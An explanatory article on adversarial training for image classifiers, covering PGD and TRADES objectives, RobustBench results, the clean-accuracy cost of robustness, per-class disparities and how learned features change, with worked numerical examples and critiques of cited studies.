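# Adversarial training, learned representations and the loss of accuracy on clean and shifted data

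## What is adversarial training, and which distributions can it shift?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs and their labels. In adversarial training, the training program first alters each photograph slightly, in the way that most increases the classifier's error, and then trains the classifier to give the right label anyway. The method addresses a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could change a network's prediction at will by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. An image built to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks trained on different data.

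Resistance usually has a price. Adversarially trained models tend to make more mistakes on clean inputs, meaning inputs that no adversary has touched; Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, put the average gap at 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack, against standard models of the same or a related design. One family of explanations traces the loss to a shifted distribution, often the distribution of the model's features (the internal activations that a network computes from an input, usually taken just before its last layer). But "shifting the distribution" can mean at least three separate things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some detail about the training procedure. (Domain-adversarial training, despite its name, is a different method: it trains features from which a second classifier cannot tell which dataset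 an input came from.)

### The objective, and one step of training

An adversary with no limits could turn any picture into any other, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as small changes to many. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that the field picked such budgets so that no allowed change would alter the true label. They also call resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

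Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ over inputs x and labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Neither problem has an exact solution for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

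$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is a step size and Π is a projection back into the budget.

Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100 and the budget is 8, so any value from 92 to 108 is allowed. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so PGD adds a step of 2, giving 105. If the gradient stays positive, a second step gives 107. A third would give 109, which is over the budget, so the projection clips it to 108. PGD updates all the pixels in the image at once, each according to the sign of its own gradient. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Training then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent, using the perturbed image in place of the original. The next time the image comes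 up, the weights have changed, so PGD computes a new perturbation from a new random start.

Adversarial training updates the network using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed point, treating that point as fixed. By Danskin's theorem, a step against this gradient reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the point is an exact maximiser. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This makes it less likely that gradient-based attacks are missing a much worse perturbation nearby, though it cannot rule one out.

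### A linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, with $w=(1,-2)$, and the input $x=(0.5, 0.1)$ has true label $y=1$. The margin $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is positive, so the prediction is correct.

An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.15 can move each coordinate by up to 0.15. The most damaging change lowers the coordinate with the positive weight and raises the one with the negative weight. This gives (0.35, 0.25) and a margin of 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so the prediction flips. In general, the adversary can reduce the margin by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In this example, the reduction is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45.

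Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that adversarial examples have a simple explanation. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an adversary can move the output by εmn, so even a tiny ε can change the output a lot when an image has thousands of pixel values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In the two-input example, only one of the four corners of the allowed box flips the prediction. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for one trained adversarially.

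With the logistic loss, adversarial training of the linear model amounts to minimising the average of

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x + b))\big)$$

where b is an offset. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y multiplying the whole bracket, which is right only when y = 1.) It is easy to follow one update by hand, taking b = 0 and a learning rate of 1. Training on the clean point moves the weights to about (1.213, −1.957); training on the perturbed point moves them to about (1.188, −1.866). The clean margin comes out at 0.411 after the clean update and 0.407 after the adversarial one. The worst-case margins are −0.065 and −0.051. So the adversarial update gives up a little margin on the clean input and gains rather more under attack. One step on one point proves nothing about deep networks, but the mechanism is visible: the perturbed input puts more pressure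 on the large negative weight, which the adversary was exploiting.

### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot check every perturbation for a large network, so they report accuracy against a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

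Many defences have seemed more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. For instance, a network can scale up its outputs until the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to use even though the predictions are as fragile as before. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two PGD variants that set their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack at fixed budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one model on the leaderboard, extra restarts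 of the gradient-free attack cut robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### TRADES, and what its weight trades

The min-max objective scores a network only on perturbed inputs. TRADES, a widely used alternative from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, scores clean inputs against their labels and adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation:

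$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, and β is 1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation. *SORA* (2026) uses a typical implementation. It measures the change in prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and sets β to 6 for CIFAR-10.

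The two terms come from splitting robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean inputs. The other is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a perturbation can push them across. The penalty never looks at the label, so a network that is consistently wrong satisfies it, and so does one that gives the same answer to everything. Only the clean loss prevents this. A larger β therefore buys stability at the expense of fit, as Zhang and colleagues measured with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10:

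| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The exchange rate worsens quickly. Going from 0.1 to 1 costs about 4 points of clean accuracy and buys 18 points of robustness; going from 1 to 5 costs another 5 and buys 6. On MNIST the same sweep cost only a quarter of a point of clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues put down to the easier task. (These robust accuracies predate AutoAttack and may be somewhat generous.)

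### Three things that can shift

Adversarial training shifts the distribution of training inputs by construction. If Q is the distribution of natural inputs and $Q_\delta$ the distribution of perturbed ones, a network that trains on a share p of perturbed inputs has the training distribution $(1-p)\,Q + p\,Q_\delta$, a mixture that *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes in similar notation. Mądry and colleagues set p to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and perturbed inputs equally, and remarked that perturbed inputs, unlike shifted or rotated copies of an image, are unlikely to occur in nature. The distribution also changes during training, because each attack depends on the current weights. Experiments can show how large the shift is. A separate classifier that reliably tells perturbed images from clean ones would show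 that it is sizeable, and *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) cites several groups that have built one.

A claim about learned features is usually that a clean photograph produces different features in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. To test this, one passes the same clean images through both networks and compares the features. Two standard networks that start from different random weights also learn different features, so the difference has to be larger than the difference between those two. Matching the networks' units one by one is meaningless because the units come in no particular order. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights of their digit classifier became more localised and easier to interpret after adversarial training, which is suggestive, but they did not compare the features of clean inputs.

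One can also hold the network fixed and compare its features for clean and perturbed images, which are claimed to occupy different regions of feature space. *Ignition Phase* (2025) expresses this separation as a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the features of the clean inputs to match the distribution of the perturbed ones. The paper hypothesizes that a period of standard training before adversarial training may shrink this distance, and that this may explain why its method works. When an attack succeeds, there must be some separation, because the last layer turns features into a prediction, so two inputs with different predictions must have different features.

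Much of the evidence here comes from batch normalisation, a layer found in most convolutional image networks. For each feature, the layer computes the mean and variance over the current batch of inputs, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances for use at test time, which provide a convenient record of how the features are distributed. A single set of averages is suitable only if the inputs come from one distribution or from similar ones, so averages computed from a mix of clean and perturbed images may fit neither kind well.

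*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares a network trained on clean ImageNet images with one trained on perturbed images. Their recorded means and variances clearly differ, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of image come from different distributions. But the networks differ as well as the images, so the result could reflect a change in how a network represents clean inputs, a gap between clean and perturbed inputs, or both. Xie and Yuille's comparison is better controlled. They passed both kinds of image through the same convolutional filters and still found different statistics, although each kind had its own normalisation layers.

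The linear example shows these shifts separately. The training input moved from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.25). If $w\cdot x$ counts as the model's one feature, the clean input's feature was 0.407 after the adversarial update instead of 0.411, a tiny change. Within the adversarially updated model, the feature is 0.407 for the clean input and −0.051 for the perturbed one. This gap of 0.458 is wide, though narrower than the 0.476 after the clean update. The shifts need not change together. A standard network under attack has a gap between clean and perturbed features without any adversarial training. A network trained with a large β might nearly close that gap and still represent clean images very differently from a standard network.

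Shifting the training inputs doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. Adversarial training lowered the test error of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is a difference of ten images in MNIST's 10,000-image test set, so it is weak evidence, but a larger network that had 1.14% error without adversarial training averaged 0.78% with it. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports better scores on unperturbed recordings for both architectures it tested, when the perturbation budget was well chosen.

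To show that a distribution shift caused a loss of accuracy, one has to change the shift and check whether accuracy recovers. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this on ImageNet in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized image classifier, reached 81.7% clean accuracy with standard training and 78.2% when trained only on perturbed images. When they trained it on perturbed images for 175 epochs and on clean images for the rest, it regained 3.3 of the 3.5 points lost, and a larger model trained this way slightly outperformed its standard counterpart. This is consistent with their hypothesis that the mismatch between training and test inputs caused the loss, but it does not rule out other causes. Finishing on clean images also retrains the features, so a network whose features had gone wrong for some other reason could have recovered in the same way.

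## How much accuracy on ordinary inputs does adversarial training cost?

EfficientNet-B3's loss of 3.5 points is fairly small. In an early comparison on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reported a loss more than twice as large, with clean accuracy of 95.2% for a standard network and 87.3% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. The figures for the adversarially trained network match those of Mądry and colleagues' network. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack, so the loss appeared only on new images.

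Papers on new defences rarely report the accuracy of a comparable standard model. They give only the defended network's clean and robust accuracy, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel set out to calculate this difference for all 186 models on RobustBench by subtracting several reference accuracies from each model's clean accuracy. One reference is the best standard model on Papers with Code, a site that collects benchmark results. Another is a standard model with the same architecture, or a related one if nobody has published a figure for the same architecture. The last column below includes only exact architecture matches. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

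| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to best standard model (points) | Mean gap to same or related architecture | Mean gap to same architecture (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

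The accuracy gap between an adversarially trained model and the best standard model also reflects other differences, such as a better architecture or far more training data. On CIFAR-100, the best standard model scores 96.08%, while a standard WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network common in robustness research, scores 80.75%. For a network of that kind, about 15 points of the gap exist without adversarial training. Bunzel also tried excluding standard models that used extra data, but the best reference stayed the same on every dataset. The filter relies on a Papers with Code flag that seems unreliable, because the best ImageNet model is CoCa, an image-text model that can hardly have been trained on ImageNet alone. The larger gap still matters to someone choosing between a robust model and the best one available, but it doesn't measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training alone.

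### How far to trust these gaps

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 models, but 94 of the matches are only proxies. For the CIFAR-100 models, Bunzel seems to have used the proxies' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by mistake. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and is listed as 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest proxy gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake. The −17.5 average therefore overstates the loss, and −14.0 is the better figure.

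The exact matches have problems too, though smaller ones. For the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses the 96.0% reported in the paper that introduced the architecture, but RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. About half of the 41 exact matches use this architecture, so using the lower figure would shrink the average gap by roughly 0.6 points. On ImageNet, Bunzel counts all 30 matches as exact, although a few of the robust models have a modified first stage. The ImageNet references also use the original training recipes even where improved ones exist, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

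Differences in training data are a bigger problem for the comparison. Many of the robust CIFAR models trained on millions of images from generative models, which RobustBench does not flag as extra data, while the standard models used no generated images. Five of the ten exact matches on CIFAR-100 are WideResNet-28-10s, and RobustBench lists their clean accuracies as 59.23% to 73.85%, or 21.5 to 6.9 points below the standard 80.75%. The gaps are 6.9 and 8.2 points for the two that used 50 million generated images, and 17.1 and 18.3 points for the two that used one million. An average of −14.0 describes none of these models well. A standard network might also gain from 50 million generated images, in which case 6.9 points understates the loss of accuracy. This is less of a problem on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data.

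Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The tables match RobustBench's own lists, so they are more reliable than the captions. The CIFAR-10 catalogue also includes four defences with robust accuracy below 2%, which is too low for them to belong in an average of robust models.

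With those corrections, the exact-match gaps fairly summarize what researchers had published by 2024, though the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 figures rest on few models. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) independently supports the ImageNet gap. It trained three sizes of XCiT, an image transformer, with and without adversarial training. The standard models reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% accuracy, and the paper estimates that adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points. There are exceptions, such as an adversarially trained ImageNet model in Bunzel's catalogue that beats its standard counterpart by 0.39 points.

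### The most robust models

Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on each of the four lists. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training, and it is less robust to attacks adapted to it. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, RobustBench lowers the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, which puts it behind a network without the operation, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The same correction changes the top model on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse below is Bunzel's and may be too high.

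The strongest ImageNet result here is not in Bunzel's catalogue. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained very large vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, and then on ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
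| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, with web data | ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the leading network is one or two points below an ordinary WideResNet with standard training, and 5.8 below the best standard model. On ImageNet, the ViT-g/14 is 7.1 points below the best standard model, and the MeanSparse Swin-L is 12.2 below. Researchers do not seem to have moved far beyond these models. The newest entry on RobustBench is from 2024, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its 21 robust ImageNet classifiers from the February 2025 leaderboard.

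### Budget and number of classes

Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy less. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image changes all 3,072 of its values by 8/255, so its Euclidean length is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The WideResNet-70-16 that leads the ℓ2 list has a clean accuracy of 95.54%, while its counterpart from the same paper, trained for the ℓ∞ budget, has 93.25%. Training with a very small budget can even raise clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) tested a scheme called half adversarial training on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. Clean accuracy rose for transformers and for MLP-Mixers (networks that use neither convolution nor attention) but fell for convolutional networks.

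The loss seems to be larger with more classes, at least in percentage points. One recipe on RobustBench gives a WideResNet-28-10 a clean accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10 and 72.58% on CIFAR-100. Against Bunzel's references, these are losses of 3.6 and 8.2 points, even though the CIFAR-100 network was trained on more generated images. The relative increase in errors is larger on CIFAR-10, where the network makes 1.9 times as many mistakes as its standard counterpart, compared with 1.4 times on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many real images per class, so the number of classes may not be the cause of its larger percentage-point loss. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a smaller average loss than CIFAR-100, though with half the perturbation budget and far more data.

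### Size and compute

Larger networks gain robustness faster than they regain clean accuracy. A 2021 paper listed on RobustBench trained three networks of increasing size with the same 100 million generated images. From the smallest to the largest, robust accuracy rose from 58.50% to 66.10%, but clean accuracy only from 87.35% to 88.74%. The quality of the images seems to matter more for clean accuracy. The middle network, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 87.50% in that paper and 92.44% in a 2023 paper that used 20 million images from better generators. (Other parts of the recipe may have changed as well.)

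Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with a formula that, for images of perfect quality, reads

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays, and worse images make it larger. Converted to accuracy, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much compute one spends. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current accelerators.

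The formula describes the TRADES loss, one part clean error to five parts sensitivity to perturbation, and does not forecast clean accuracy separately. The loss could therefore fall while clean accuracy hardly changes. The trained networks suggest something like this. The WideResNet-82-8 reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, and the larger WideResNet-94-16, trained with more compute, added 0.6 and 2.1 points respectively. Similarly, in the web-scale ImageNet models of Wang and colleagues, ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14 both have a clean accuracy of 83.9%, while robust accuracy rises from 69.8% to 71.0%.

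The images themselves may account for part of the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team and GPT-4 the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network. They classed 727 as invalid because too few of the four raters could recognise the labelled object with any confidence. These images make up 7% of the test set and conflict with the assumption behind the 8/255 budget, that no allowed change alters the true label. Three raters from the research team are weak evidence, but if the result holds, some of the errors counted against the network's robustness are correct perceptions of the altered images. The team's preliminary results indicate that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case the network is learning some wrong labels.

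### Some classes lose far more than others

An average loss of eight points can hide a class that loses more than twenty. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 both ways and compared the errors class by class. These are the two hardest and the two easiest classes for the standard network:

| Class | Clean error, standard training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Error under attack, adversarial training (%) |
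|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

(The paper's text gives 32.8% for the clean error on cats after adversarial training, but its abstract matches the table.) The standard network misclassified every attacked image in all four classes. Cats therefore lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. The proportional increase in clean error was more even across classes, since errors on cars also more than tripled.

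Xu and colleagues explain the unevenness with a model of two equally common Gaussian classes, the harder of which is more spread out. An adversary pushes every point towards the other class, so the best robust linear classifier is the best standard classifier for the same two classes with their centres closer together. Its boundary is nearer the harder class than the original standard boundary was. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the hard class has its centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class has its centre at −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The best standard boundary is at about −0.78, with a clean error of 3.0% on the hard class and 1.3% on the easy one. If the adversary can move each point by up to 1, the best boundary shifts to −0.34, which raises the hard class's clean error to 4.7% and lowers the easy class's to 0.4%.

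In this model the easy class gains accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 cars and ships lost accuracy too. The model may explain why the drop in accuracy differs between classes, but some other mechanism must explain most of the drop. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across datasets, architectures and training schedules, and attributes them partly to some classes sharing features with others. Giving the weak classes more weight in the training loss narrowed the differences but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

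## How do the learned features change?

Adversarial training can change two networks' features in different ways yet reduce their clean accuracy by the same amount, so researchers have to measure the features directly to see how they changed. The simplest measurements compare one network's features for the clean and perturbed versions of an image.

### How far an attack moves the features

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used three such measures. Normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed features, divided by the median distance between the features of two clean images. Without the division, a network that happens to use larger numbers would look less stable. To compute nearest-neighbour recovery, one finds the ten clean images whose features lie closest to those of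 a perturbed image, and checks whether its own clean version is among them. The recovery rate is the share of perturbed images that pass. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) ignores the pairing and compares the two clouds of features as wholes:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean}\,k(x,x') + \operatorname{mean}\,k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{mean}\,k(x,y)$$

The variables x and x′ run over the clean features, y and y′ run over the perturbed ones, and k is a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between points grows. If the two sets of features coincide, the terms cancel.

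The measures can disagree. Suppose two clean images have the features 0 and 4 on a single axis, and an attack swaps them. Each point moves by the distance between the clean points, so the normalised displacement is 1, and the recovery rate with one nearest neighbour is 0. But the MMD is 0, which would normally mean that the attack had not changed the features.

Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had standard training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. For every combination of training attack, test attack and budget, displacement was no larger in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones. One of the attacks was FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by ε. Under FGSM at the largest budget, displacement was 0.414 for the standard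 networks and 0.206 for those trained on FGSM.

The study's main claim is that robust accuracy and representational stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways. When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, those trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, the same networks had the largest displacement and the lowest recovery rate at the three largest budgets.

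Most of this reversal seems to come from unequal tests. The study's ℓ∞ attack scales the gradient so that only the steepest pixel moves by the full ε, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by that amount. At the largest budget, with the same nominal ε, the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack and 2.63 for FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues point out this imbalance. At the middle budget, a standard network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to FGSM and only 5.5 to the ℓ∞ attack. When every network is tested with FGSM, ranking them by accuracy or by displacement gives the same order at the three largest budgets, with the FGSM-trained networks first and the ℓ∞-trained ones last. Even so, at the largest budget, training on the ℓ∞ attack removed 16% of the accuracy loss under FGSM but 28% of the displacement.

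A second reason for caution is that the main figures come from a three-dimensional map of the features, made with a visualisation method, rather than from the 64 features themselves. Under FGSM at the second-largest budget, the recovery rate of the standard networks was 25% on the map and 87% in the original features, so most of the apparent damage comes from reducing the features to three dimensions.

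The study's appendix reports a clean accuracy of 89.3% for the standard networks and a higher average in 13 of the 15 adversarial settings. Narrowing the gap between clean and perturbed features therefore did not have to reduce clean accuracy here. However, the networks were tiny and had very little training data, and MNIST showed almost no trade-off under TRADES either.

### How tightly a class gathers

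Features can also be described by their within-class spread, which is how far the features of one class scatter around their mean, relative to the distances between class means. If a network has one feature, with values 1 and 3 for two cats and 7 and 9 for two dogs, the class means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5. The variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 9, so the ratio is 0.11. With many features, the same calculation uses covariance matrices.

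If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, this ratio falls towards zero. In this process, called neural collapse, the features of each class converge to a single point, and the class means spread out at equal angles, about 96 degrees for ten classes. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether it persists under adversarial attack. They trained two convolutional networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255, and repeated the experiments on ten ImageNet classes.

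In the standard networks, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the collapsed features, but an attack moved the features of perturbed images from their own class mean to near another. This is close to the swap in the example above, and MMD alone could mislead here. The attack's effect grows through the layers. When Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer of a standard network, they got about 40% right, although the complete network misclassified the same images.

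Adversarial training produced neural collapse for both clean and perturbed training images. Their features converged to the same class means, with those of perturbed images scattered more widely. TRADES did not produce collapse. Its within-class spread was roughly ten times as large for clean and perturbed images, even though both parts of its training loss also approached zero. Since both methods produce robust networks, robustness doesn't require collapse. The effect of adversarial training on feature geometry also depends on the robust objective.

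None of this structure carries over to new images. Test features did not collapse in any of the networks, and they were even further from collapse after adversarial training than after standard training. The accuracy loss also appears on new images, but the looser clustering of test features could be a result of the errors as well as their cause, since the features of a misclassified image will usually lie far from the mean of its true class.

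### What the features respond to

Distances say little about which patterns in a picture a network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied this by editing the training data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. In a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has chosen the worst perturbation for each image:

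$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean inputs, but an adversary can perturb those inputs so that the feature points to the wrong label. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on features the adversary can manipulate in this way.

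Ilyas and colleagues first built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10, meant to contain only the features used by a network adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. For each training image, say a cat, they picked another image at random, say a truck. They used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to change the truck's pixels so that the network's features for the image nearly matched those for the cat, then labelled the result "cat". Traces of the truck may remain, but because the starting image was random, they don't predict the label over the whole dataset. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network. They then used standard training to train new networks on each dataset and tested them on the ordinary test images.

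| Training of the network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 (%) | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, control images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network trained on robustified images gained a fair amount of robustness without training on adversarial examples, and the control network gained none. So the two original networks must have relied on different features. When Ilyas and colleagues used attacks of up to 2,500 steps, accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later found only limited robustness when they attacked such a network with AutoAttack under the ℓ∞ norm. The images were made for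 ℓ2 attacks, so this finding limits the scope of the earlier result more than it overturns it.

The next experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify clean images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled. A picture labelled "dog" might still show a cat, for example, and only the perturbation connects it to that label.

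A new network trained on these images, with targets chosen at random, classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, the target for each image was the class that follows its true class on the list. The visible content then consistently predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned it would do worse than guessing on the test images. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of them correctly. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the harsher version.

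When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the CIFAR-10 scores dropped to 25.2% and 5.8%. In the shifted version, the new network gave 65.5% of the test images the label of the next class, which shows that it had learned the visible content. Perturbations that target an adversarially trained network evidently contain few of the subtle predictive patterns that standard networks learn.

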